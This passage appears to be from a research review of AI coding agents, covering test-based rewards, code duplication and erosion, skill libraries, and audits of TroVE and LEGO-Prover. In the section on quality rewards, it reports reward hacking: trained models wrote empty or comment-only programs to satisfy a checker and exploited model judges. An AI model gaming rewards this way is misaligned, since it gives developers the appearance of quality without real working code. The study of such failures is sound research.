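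The trained models are small by current standards, ranging from 1.7 billion parameters in SkillRise to 32 billion in SAGE. Larger models might gain more from this kind of training, since SkillRise's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld was 3.1 points with its 1.7-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points with its 4-billion-parameter model. But stored tools may also save stronger models less work, as noted earlier, and we can't tell from tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters which effect is larger for today's leading agents.

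## Does rewarding code only for passing tests erode abstraction and maintainability?

In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software and found that test execution is the main reward for writing and repairing code. By the zero-gradient argument, training on this reward gives an agent no reason to call a shared function instead of copying its code, as long as both versions are equally likely to pass.

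Many programmers suspect that rewarding models only for passing tests is making code worse. Their suspicion combines three claims: model-written code is repetitive and reuses little, it gets worse as agents extend it, and reinforcement learning on test results is the cause. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others. Agents could repeat code, and do so more as a project grows, for reasons unrelated to tests.

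### Do agents repeat code that already exists?

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) studied 617 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before they are accepted) to crewAI, an open-source project for building agents. For each new function, excluding those only moved or renamed, they used a model trained on code to find the most similar function already in the project. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity among its new functions. The average score was 0.287 for pull requests by agents and 0.153 for those by people.

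The gap is large, but it comes from one project, and two similar functions aren't always redundant. Taking the highest similarity also raises the scores of pull requests that add many functions. Reviewers didn't seem bothered by the agents' code. In a wider set of 3,858 pull requests, an emotion classifier detected less anger and disgust in comments on agents' work than in comments on people's, but this doesn't show whether the reviewers had noticed any duplication.

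Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* They built 75 series of five tasks each on existing Python libraries. Whatever the agent writes for one task stays in the project for the next. Each task's reference solution calls certain existing functions, and the researchers counted how many of these the agent also called.

The best combination of model and agent software missed 24.3% of the library's relevant functions and 13.6% of those the agent had written itself. The weakest missed about half of the library's and a third of the agent's own. The agents had read nearly all of their own relevant functions during the task, so they usually knew where the code was. Ma and colleagues count a function as read if the agent views even one line of it. Some of these misses may be harmless, because an agent can have a good reason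 to solve a task differently from the reference solution.

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, can judge code more broadly than tests can. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by agents, most of which had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, didn't tell them which patches came from AI. It also included 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for that strictness, METR estimates that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' passing patches.

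This is good evidence that tests miss things maintainers care about, but weak evidence about reuse. Some patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. The "code quality" category covers verbosity and ignoring a project's conventions as well as duplication. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for good or bad design. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while people usually revise their patches after review. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025.

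### Facts that only one proof uses

Agents also write large libraries of mathematics in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A proved fact in Lean is much like a function. Other proofs can use it if the author names it and proves it separately, but not if the author proves it in the middle of a longer proof.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, November 2026) compared four AI-written libraries with three that people write or review line by line. The largest human-written one, Mathlib, is Lean's standard mathematics library. The table shows how much of each library's text belongs to theorems and definitions that exactly one other part of the library uses. It also gives the number of facts proved inside each theorem's proof, and the share of theorems and definitions marked private so that other files can't use them.

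| Library | Written by | Lines (thousands) | Text used once | Facts inside each proof | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 2,358 | 31% | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 49 | 36% | 0.31 | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 207 | 43% | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 713 | 37% | 0.81 | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 6,500 | 42% | 0.89 | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1,836 | 51% | 1.61 | 18.7% |
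| Atlas | AI | 1,805 | 61% | 3.22 | 37.1% |

In both Atlas and CSLib Frontier, at least half of the text is in parts used exactly once. Most of these parts lead to further results, so the libraries contain long chains of lemmas that are each used only to prove the next one. Splitting a proof this way makes it easier to read but produces little that other proofs can share.

The other two AI-written libraries look much better on this measure. Both have less text that is used only once than PhysLib, which people wrote. The difference between AI-written and human-written libraries is clearer in the last two columns, where all four AI-written libraries fall outside the range of the human-written ones.

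Asher and Pellegrino warn against attributing these differences to AI authorship. Mathlib's contributors have reorganised it over many years, while the other libraries are younger. The libraries also differ in subject and size, and a bigger library has more places to reuse a fact. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Tau Ceti is nearly three times as large as Mathlib and still has more text used once. The count also covers only uses within a library, so it misses reuse such as CSLib Frontier's use of results from CSLib.

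How people write proofs also depends on their purpose. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which have an average of 0.89 facts inside each proof, the same as Tau Ceti. People who want to prove one result apparently write much as the AI systems do. But they mark only 3.3% of their theorems and definitions private, so purpose doesn't explain why the AI systems hide so much from other files.

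### Does the code get worse as agents extend it?

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents build 36 programs from scratch and then extend them, over a total of 196 stages. One program, a search tool for source code, only has to handle Python files at first. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and three more languages. If the agent scatters Python-specific code throughout the first version, it will have more to rewrite later. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design it later has to extend. It never sees the tests, and each stage starts a new session that carries over only the code from the previous stage.

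Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. They first give each function $f$ a weight

$$\mathrm{mass}(f) = \mathrm{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\mathrm{SLOC}(f)}$$

where SLOC is its number of lines and CC is its cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of 9 lines with a complexity of 2. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 6 each, so erosion is 200/260, or 0.77.

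Erosion rose in 77% of the attempts and verbosity in 75.5%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth stage, the function had 240 lines and read seven options by hand, each with its own nearly identical pair of branches. The agent had not written a helper function for them.

Agents' programs averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 human-written Python projects. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per stage in the agents' programs as it did between sampled changes to the human projects. This second comparison is weak because each stage adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a change to a mature project may barely affect its average. Nobody asked people to build the same 36 programs, so we don't know how much people's code would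 have declined.

Ma and colleagues also tested repeated extension. The share of task series in which an agent had duplicated an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. This measure is cumulative, so the rise doesn't by itself show that agents got worse. A constant 13.8% chance of duplication in each task would bring the share to about 52% by the end. Better evidence of decline is that agents called 83.9% of their own relevant functions in the second task but only 69.1% in the fifth, even though the instructions kept listing those functions. The share of relevant functions they opened in the original library also fell, from 83.6% in the first task to 35.4% in the fifth.

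Newer models write less repetitive code, though their functions are still complicated. By November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard listed a GPT-6 Astra run with a verbosity of 0.158, below the human average, and an erosion of 0.559, well above it. Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest listed effort had a verbosity of 0.240 and an erosion of 0.495. The trend isn't uniform, as 20% of the lines in one GPT-6 Sol run were duplicates. A better prompt may account for some of the difference between models. The leaderboard doesn't label the prompts, although its three GPT-5.4 entries match the three prompts in the original study.

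Prompts make a large difference. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, the average erosion of its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The code started out much better, but still tended to get worse at about the same rate from stage to stage.

Code can also have too much abstraction. In a blog post about early 2026 models, Orlanski says Claude Opus 4.6 copies and pastes too much and GPT-5.3 Codex adds too many layers of abstraction. An agent that learned only to write more functions could replace excessive copying with excessive abstraction.

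### Is training on test results the cause?

Kovačič and colleagues suspected that rewards for correctness were part of the reason agents barely improved code that already worked. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same model before and after reinforcement learning that rewards passing tests. No published comparison of this kind appears to measure code duplication or reuse.

In the closest study, *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with a reward based only on tests. On programming problems, they measured how often a solution passed every test and how often it passed MyPy, which checks Python code for missing or inconsistent data types. On database tasks, they measured how often the code was safe from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database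 command into a field meant for ordinary text. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model size | Passes all tests | Passes the type check | Safe from SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.7 → 25.1 | 21.8 → 17.3 | 54.1 → 4.7 |
| 3 billion | 49.9 → 56.1 | 14.1 → 14.6 | 45.9 → 8.2 |
| 7 billion | 59.0 → 66.7 | 15.8 → 15.0 | 88.2 → 5.9 |

Type-check results hardly changed for the two larger models, and the smallest model's drop could be due to chance. So training on tests did little harm on the only measure related to maintainability. But type checking doesn't measure reuse, since a program can pass MyPy with the same function copied into it ten times.

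The collapse in security shows how much a reward can damage something it leaves out. A drop this large at all three sizes suggests that unsafe code passed the tests more easily, perhaps because pasting the user's text straight into a database command is simpler. By the same reasoning, training on tests should discourage reuse only if code that reuses existing functions passes less often.

In an experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-plus either no information about its earlier work, a list of the functions it had written, or the complete source code of those functions.

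| Information in the prompt | Own functions reused (%) | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 72.4 |
| List of functions | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Complete source code | 29.2 | 70.2 |

The list more than doubled reuse, but the share of tests passed stayed about the same. A reward based on these tests would therefore have given the agent almost no reason to reuse its functions, and almost no reason to avoid them. (The prompt with the list also encouraged reuse, which may have mattered as much as the list itself.)

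On SlopCodeBench, there are some signs that cleaner code scores lower. The prompt that cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half also reduced the share of stages in which it passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Training on those results would push the model back toward messier code. But GPT-5.3 Codex's score on this measure didn't fall, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the prompt when the tests covered only the newest stage. The effect seems to vary by model, and all these differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

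Other kinds of training may also encourage long code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites evidence that training on human preferences rewards longer answers and that the GRPO training algorithm has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Neither of the cited studies measured code quality, so their relevance to repetitive code is a guess. If the GRPO bias does affect code, some of the harm would come from the algorithm and could occur with any reward.

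Code quality can improve as models become more capable. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones tended to write more maintainable code. METR found that code quality mostly improved from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Developers change many things between models, including data and rewards, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of rewarding code for passing tests. But they make it unlikely that such rewards harm code quality so much that the rest of a model's training can't offset the harm.

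### What happens when training rewards quality?

Developers could add code quality to the reward, but it is hard to find a measure that stays accurate once a model is trained to raise it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a good reward must take little compute, be true to what people want, and be hard to cheat. Tests take little compute and are fairly hard to cheat, but they cover only a small part of what people want. A language model acting as judge can consider much more, but a model in training can learn to exploit the judge. For example, judges that only read the code can end up rewarding longer code.

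Automatic checkers have a cruder weakness, which is that they find no faults in code that does nothing. When Yao and colleagues first tried a reward based only on whether a checker found problems, the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. Kadam's review describes the same flaw in other measures, including one case where effectively empty output got a perfect maintainability score. In another study the review covers, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied an automatic checker.

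The failure isn't inevitable. In Yao and colleagues' later experiments on programming problems, the quality-only reward cut the smallest model's success rate from 19.7% to 4.4%, but the 7-billion-parameter model's rate fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%. Larger models may already write working code so reliably that they don't find the empty answer during training.

Yao and colleagues' solution was to combine the two rewards:

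$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the checker finds no issues and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests passed. The reward weights the two equally, and code that won't run gets −1. The 7-billion-parameter model passed all the tests on 66.7% of problems whether it was trained with this reward or on tests alone. Its code passed the type check on 92.3% of problems with this reward, compared with 15.0% when it was trained on tests alone.

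An average can still reward code that does nothing. An empty file that runs without an error gets 0.5 for having no faults, the same score as a working program that is missing one type label. Masud and colleagues recommend counting softer qualities only after the code passes its tests, as a method called Posterior-GRPO does. The empty file then gets nothing, and a model gains nothing by tidying code that doesn't work.

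This prevents the worst cheating, but the model still learns only what the checker measures. Kadam trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to pass tests with no warnings from code checkers. Kadam compared it with the untrained model, giving each four tries and using tests and the same kind of checker to pick the untrained model's best answer.

| Method | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Complexity per function | Judge's score (1–5) |
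|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no training | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Best of four, no training | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| Best of four, after training | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

Training cut the number of warnings by a third compared with choosing from four answers generated without it. The judge was another language model, and its assessments of the two differed little. Such training is useful to a team that wants fewer warnings, but the result is weak evidence that the code is easier to work with.

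None of these rewards measures whether the next programmer or agent can build on the code. Helper functions and clear structure are useful mainly when someone changes the program, which happens after training has scored it. Training could reward this benefit by treating a whole SlopCodeBench program as a single episode and crediting the early design with success at later stages. SkillRise and SkillOS use the same kind of cross-task credit for skills. The signal would be noisy, as it is for them, and each attempt would take much longer.

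### Does maintainable code still matter if rewriting is cheap?

Losing abstraction and maintainability may not matter much. People value maintainable code because bad code takes them a long time to change. If an agent can replace a whole program in days, keeping it tidy is less useful. In the break-even rule, fast rewriting lowers $s$, the saving from each later use, so fewer shared functions are worth writing.

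Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines of code. Agents can also redesign a system as they rewrite it. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), an agent must rebuild the live collaboration system of a document editor called Proof. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, while two senior human engineers scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 33.5, so this ability is improving quickly, at least on the one codebase in the benchmark.

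SlopCodeBench offers some support for this argument. Agents built each program over three to eight stages, and the prompt that produced cleaner code didn't raise the share of stages in which any of the three models passed every test. It also made each stage more expensive. If messy code held agents back, cleaner code should have helped them in later stages. However, the programs were small enough that an agent could probably read most of the code each time, and the benefit might appear only in projects too large for that.

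Results from real projects are less encouraging. Kadam's review describes a study of GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a coding assistant. Development sped up a lot at first, but the speed-up faded, while the increase in code complexity and warnings from code checkers lasted. Messy code may have eventually slowed people down, though enthusiasm for the new assistant could also have worn off. If agents were already making up for messy code by rewriting it with little effort, the complexity should have come down again.

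Agents also don't seem to rewrite much unless someone asks them to. In SlopCodeBench, they were free to start over at every stage but usually patched bad designs instead. The amount of code they changed fell from 97% of the program's size early on to 30% late in the process. Meanwhile, the average cost of a stage more than doubled, though some of that increase must come from larger programs and harder tasks.

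Bun was also an unusually good candidate for a rewrite. When a program moves to a new language, the new version should do what the old one did, so people can run both and compare. A company with ten slightly different copies of its login code has no single version to compare against. An agent could rewrite all ten in minutes, but someone would first have to find out which differences are mistakes and which ones users depend on, a problem that one shared function would have prevented.

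A rewrite can also introduce new faults. On a benchmark of security-sensitive changes to real projects, Kadam found that leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. That code would pass ordinary tests. As writing code takes less effort, checking it becomes a larger share of the total work, and duplicated code gives people more to check.

Even a fast rewrite can't prevent the harm the original code has already caused. Proof needed a new design because the old one kept crashing, and its users had lost access to important work before it was rewritten.

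## How can we tell whether an agent-made tool is worth having?

Under the break-even rule, a tool is worth having if it saves more resources on later tasks than it takes to write and keep. The saving is hard to observe because it depends on what the agent would have done without the tool. Researchers often report something easier to measure, such as how often the agent called its tools or whether the whole system scored higher.

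### Why call counts mislead

The table compares two tools over 100 tasks, using invented numbers of tokens. Each tool's description adds 10 tokens to every task.

| Tool | Calls | Saved per call | Total saved | Writing it | Carrying its description | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date formatter | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| Scanned-invoice reader | 3 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | +8,000 |

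The agent could have formatted each date with a line of ordinary code, so the date function saved very little work. Without the invoice reader, it would have had to work out three times how to extract a table from an image. Counting calls also gives equal weight to a call that returned a wrong answer and one that kept the task from failing.

Agents can reuse their tools heavily and gain nothing. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, GPT-5.5 wrote ten tools while doing banking, consulting and legal work, and used all ten on later tasks. Opus 4.8 wrote 32 and reused 14. On tasks where the two models called their own tools, they used an average of 63,000 more tokens than on the same tasks with only the command line, and their scores were almost identical.

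Reuse rates also depend on what counts as reuse. *CUAWright* counts a file as reused if it appears in two separate commands, even within one task, so its figure of 24.7% doesn't show how many files would help with a different task. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a desktop agent whose library records which task each skill came from. Those records showed that the agent, when working in the image editor GIMP, retrieved skills from tasks other than the current one.

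Call counts are more useful for finding tools to delete. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tested agents that repeatedly improve their own solutions to research problems. Keeping a library of lessons raised average performance by 2.1%, and deleting the lessons the agent kept passing over added another 4.1%. In one test, pruning left 31 lessons instead of 312.

### Emptying the library or removing part of it

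A more direct test is to run the same agent with and without its library, as Wang, Yan and colleagues did with SAGE. This separates the library's contribution from what the model learned during training. *Skill-V* (2026) uses a variant of this test on an agent whose library changed while it trained. With the model's weights fixed, the agent succeeded on 88.99% of tasks with the initial library and 95.30% with the final one, so the changes to the library raised the success rate by about six percentage points.

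The test overstates the library's value if it also removes the extra prompts, model calls and checks that usually come with a library, since these might help even if the library were useless. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) measures the effects of the library and the surrounding software separately. For GPT-OSS-20B, the surrounding software added 5.2 points and the improved library another 10.2. For the other three models tested, the improved library added at most 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

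Researchers can remove one tool at a time to see which ones matter, which emptying the whole library doesn't show. The EASE study undid individual edits in much the same way. But the results are misleading when tools overlap. If a library has two login functions, removing either one changes nothing, so both look worthless, even though removing both would lower the agent's performance. Detecting a difference of a few points also takes hundreds of runs per tool.

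Removing tools in groups takes less work than removing them one at a time. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) gives each skill a usefulness score based only on its description and the task instructions, then splits the library at the median. With the same tasks and the same number of skills per task, agents did better with the high-scoring half in all six comparisons. This shows that a score that is easy to compute can find the better half of a library before anyone tests it, but it doesn't prove that any particular skill is good.

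Li describes SWE-Skills-Bench, which compares results with and without each of 49 public software skills supplied to the agent. The average pass rate rose by only 1.2%. Thirty-nine of the skills did not improve results, and three made them worse.

### Does the benefit carry over to new tasks?

Any test on the tasks that shaped a library can reward it for memorising them. Held-out transfer avoids this by measuring the library's effect on tasks that played no part in building it. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, compared six ways of making skills on six benchmarks, using the same model throughout. They calculated each skill's gain over the agent with no skill, first on the training tasks and then on new tasks of the same kind:

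$$\text{retention} = G_{\text{test}} - G_{\text{train}}$$

A skill that adds 10 points in training and 4 on new tasks has a retention of −6. Of the 36 finished skills, 21 helped in training. Five of these kept their whole gain on the new tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Some shrinkage would happen by chance, because picking the skills that did well in training favours the lucky ones. But the agent did worse on the new tasks with 10 of the 36 skills than with no skill.

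Skills that transferred badly often turned a fix for one task into a rule for all of them. One skill told the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. An edit changed this to always creating one, which raised the training score by 5 points and lowered the test score by 5. A language model that only read the finished skills usually predicted which of two would do better on new tasks, matching the test results on 108 of 126 pairs. It was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit, so measuring that effect still requires running the edited skill.

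Piao and colleagues also tried keeping only a general guide to creating skills. The agent used the guide to write a new skill for each task, then discarded that skill. This beat the best existing method on every benchmark, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. But the agent could also check its work and retry once, which the other methods didn't allow, so some of the lead may come from the extra attempt.

Skills transfer less reliably to tasks that differ more from the ones they were learned on. In *GRASP* (2026), skills learned on one version of a medical-records benchmark worked about as well on the other version as skills learned on that version (78.1% against 76.9%). On a third medical benchmark, the agent scored 51.5% with no skills and 58.2% with skills learned on that benchmark, but only 45.7% to 48.3% with skill libraries from elsewhere.

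A library built for one model can also be used by another. In all 18 such transfers in *EvoMoSkill* (2026), the new model did better with the library than with no skills, though it always did better still with a library built for it. Results were less consistent across the 120 transfers in *SkillGen*, where 70% did no harm and 42% raised scores by more than five points. A held-out score therefore applies to the combination of a library and the model using it.

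### How TroVE and LEGO-Prover work

TroVE and LEGO-Prover both reported that a growing library improved performance in mathematics, and other researchers have since examined both closely.

*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) gives CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, a stream of questions to answer by writing Python. The model writes 15 programs for each question. It is told to import a function from the library in five of them, create a new function in another five, and do neither in the rest. The system runs all 15 and keeps the most common answer, choosing the simplest program if there is a tie. Any new function in the chosen program goes into the library. Every 200 questions, the system deletes rarely used functions, which in practice are those with fewer than two uses.

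TroVE has no access to the correct answers. It beat ordinary programming in all seven subjects of MATH, a set of competition problems, although Wang, Neubig and Fried reported the best of five runs for each method.

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that turns proofs written in ordinary language into Isabelle, a proof-checking language like Lean. Its library contains lemmas, which are small proved facts that larger proofs can use. The system has two parts that run at the same time:

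- **The prover** breaks a problem's proof into steps and suggests lemmas that might help. It retrieves similar lemmas from the library and writes a formal proof that can copy or adapt them. Lemmas that pass Isabelle's check go into the library, and the statements of those that fail join a list of requests.
- **The evolver** tries to prove the requested lemmas and rewrites stored ones in more general forms.

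With ChatGPT and up to 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier system. By the end, its library held 22,532 lemmas, about 89% of which came from the evolver.

In a smaller test in *LEGO-Prover*, with 50 attempts per problem, the full system solved 50.4% of problems and a version without the library solved 47.1%. The second version also had no evolver, so it used less compute and had fewer chances to retry a failed lemma. *LEGO-Prover* also reports that the proofs for 24% of 135 solved problems used a retrieved lemma. About half of those proofs copied the lemma, and the rest imitated it. But each lemma could have helped with only one problem.

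### How rare was reuse?

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) counted how many times the same lemma appeared in solutions to different problems. A lemma that appears in two solutions counts as reused once, because the first appearance isn't reuse. They searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for exact copies, then for the lemma's name alone, in case the model had changed a comment or some spacing.

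Of more than 20,000 lemmas, 1,233 appeared in the prompts that led to a solution. One was reused word for word, and only once. A search by name found six that were reused, none more than once.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE because no logs had been published. Its final libraries contained 15 functions, not counting import statements. Across 3,201 questions, correct solutions reused these functions only three times: a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

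Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed sharing between problems while changing as little else as possible. For LEGO-Prover, every problem got its own library and request list. This version solved only one problem fewer than the original. They suggest that the system's real advantage was self-correction, because the evolver keeps retrying lemmas that the prover got wrong. But their test had only 12 problems and two trials, and a library has little chance to prove useful on so few problems.

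A version of TroVE with tool importing turned off, but still with 15 programs per question, did better than the original on three of four subjects, and significantly so on two. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. TroVE's gains here likely came from self-consistency, which means taking the most common of many answers.

The second audit looked for looser kinds of reuse. A lemma might serve as a model for a new one, much as a programmer copies an old script and edits it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) calls this soft use, or soft reuse if the same lemma helps with at least two problems. In effect, the paper measures the share of a lemma's words that also appear in the proof in the same order. If 14 words of a 20-word lemma appear in order, the match is 70%.

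Some similarity arises by chance, so they compared the lemmas given to the prover with others that the system had written but not retrieved. The lemmas given to the prover matched individual proofs more closely, which is evidence of soft use. The difference disappeared when they counted only lemmas that closely matched two different proofs. They also found no word-for-word reuse in 273 solutions by three newer models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. LEGO-Prover does use its lemmas, but nearly always for only one problem.

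### Do the gains survive equal compute?

A simpler explanation for TroVE's lead may be that it generates 15 programs per question. Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* by giving ordinary programming 15 attempts as well. Its accuracy rose from the published 12% to 24%, while TroVE scored 22% in their rerun. They concluded that the original baseline had probably had far fewer attempts.

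They also fixed a fault that lowered TroVE's score. Its code chose one answer from each of three groups of five programs and then voted among those three answers, instead of voting among all 15. With a single vote, TroVE reached 25%, a lead of one point that was not statistically significant. Even with a perfect method of picking the right answer from the 15, TroVE would have scored 44% and ordinary programming 43%.

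Berlot-Attwell and colleagues similarly compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method with no library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and 14 times as much when both methods used o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all test problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
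| GPT-4o, a fifth of them | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, a tenth of them | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover appears to beat Draft-Sketch-Prove when both get the same number of attempts, but not when both spend the same amount of money. Limiting LEGO-Prover's budget could be unfair because a library needs time to grow, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove enough extra attempts to match the cost of a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove kept up with LEGO-Prover using GPT-4o and stayed well ahead using GPT-4o-mini. They couldn't afford this test with o3-mini.

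Like the break-even rule, the result of an equal-compute test depends on how many tasks the compute spent building the library is spread over. Counting more tasks could reverse the result for a library that is actually reused, but not for LEGO-Prover, whose lemmas were hardly ever reused. Tests should therefore report the compute spent building a library separately from the compute spent using it.

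### Where reuse is real

The audits are strong evidence about two systems on mathematics problems, but the choice of problems may explain much of the result. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that MATH questions are too varied to share much code, and that standard Python libraries already contain most of the code they do share.

Household chores in ALFWorld have much more in common. *FlowEvo* (2026) describes an agent that turns successful attempts into reusable workflows. Reusing them raised its success rate from 38.8% to 80.6%. Over 134 tasks, the library settled at seven workflows, roughly one for each type of chore. In a typical run, token use fell sharply at the first reuse, around the tenth task, and then stayed at or below that of an agent with no skills, so extra computing on each task probably doesn't explain the gain.

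Training for reuse also seems to help. SAGE and Skill-V both trained their agents with a library, and both agents did better with the library's contents than without them. But SAGE's tasks came in groups of three near-copies, so its result also depends on the similarity between tasks in each group.

The evidence that stronger models reuse tools better is mixed. GPT-5.5 reused all ten of its office tools without benefit. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a robot test in which a model succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with its own library and 60.6% with one that another model had written. The model could evidently benefit from good skills but hadn't written them itself.

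Robot experiments also provide some direct evidence of skill reuse on different tasks. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), both agents tested finished faster with a skill from another task than with no skill, but only one succeeded more often on the first try.

### Tests over a stream of related tasks

Benchmarks from 2026 test more directly whether an agent can build a library as it works. *SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SkillFlow-Bench, in which an agent builds a separate library for each family of tasks. The tasks in a family follow the same steps but involve different subjects and files, and run from easy to hard. Before updating its skills, the agent gets a description of what was missing or wrong in its last attempt.

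The table shows six of the eleven models. A task counts as using a skill if the agent reads or calls at least one.

| Model | Tasks using a skill (%) | Success without skills (%) | Success with skills (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.9 | 52.4 | 46.4 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 33.1 | 36.8 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 49.4 | 55.4 | +6.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.9 | 55.4 | 56.0 | +0.6 |
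| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.8 | 62.7 | 71.1 | +8.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 32.5 | 28.3 | 34.9 | +6.6 |

Across all eleven models, the correlation between skill use and improvement is about −0.2, which is consistent with no relationship given so few models. Keeping the library small doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each wrote about one skill per family, and one improved and the other got worse.

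The design makes reuse easier than it would be in ordinary work. Each family has its own library, so the agent never has to pick the right skill from a large mixed collection, and closely related tasks follow nearly every skill it writes. The agent without skills also gets no feedback from earlier tasks, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what went wrong last time, which a short note could record just as well as a skill could.

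### Why heavy library use need not mean better adaptation

*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) examined how much of an agent's program came from a library. Models wrote programs to control a simulated robot in five tasks, such as hanging up a tool and plugging in a USB-C cable. People supplied the skills, which included expert routines for these tasks and 30 general ones for seeing, grasping and planning movements. Each model wrote a first program, then revised it after each of two rounds of feedback.

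Chen and colleagues traced every line of the first programs and counted a line as new code if it matched nothing in the library. The table gives the percentage of new code alongside success in new situations.

| Model | New code (%) | Success before feedback (%) | Success after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, very high effort | 24 | 45 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 67 | 77 |
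| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 | 44 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4–7 | 43 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4–7 | 45 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | 4–7 | 39 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4–7 | 38 | 44 |

The models that relied most on the library improved least. Chen and colleagues report that the skills were sufficient for these tasks, and a human-written program succeeded 82% of the time. The weaker models couldn't change or extend a skill that didn't quite fit. If a stored grasping routine holds a wrench at the wrong angle, calling it again after every failure raises the reuse count without fixing the grip.

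This doesn't show that writing new code causes improvement, because a model that is better at understanding failures may also be better at seeing where a supplied skill falls short. The measure also requires an exact match, so some of the "new" code may be library code with a small change, such as a different number. The comparison covers only seven models, none of which wrote the skills. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high share of library code as a sign of success, and training that adds a reward for every skill call could encourage the wrong behavior.

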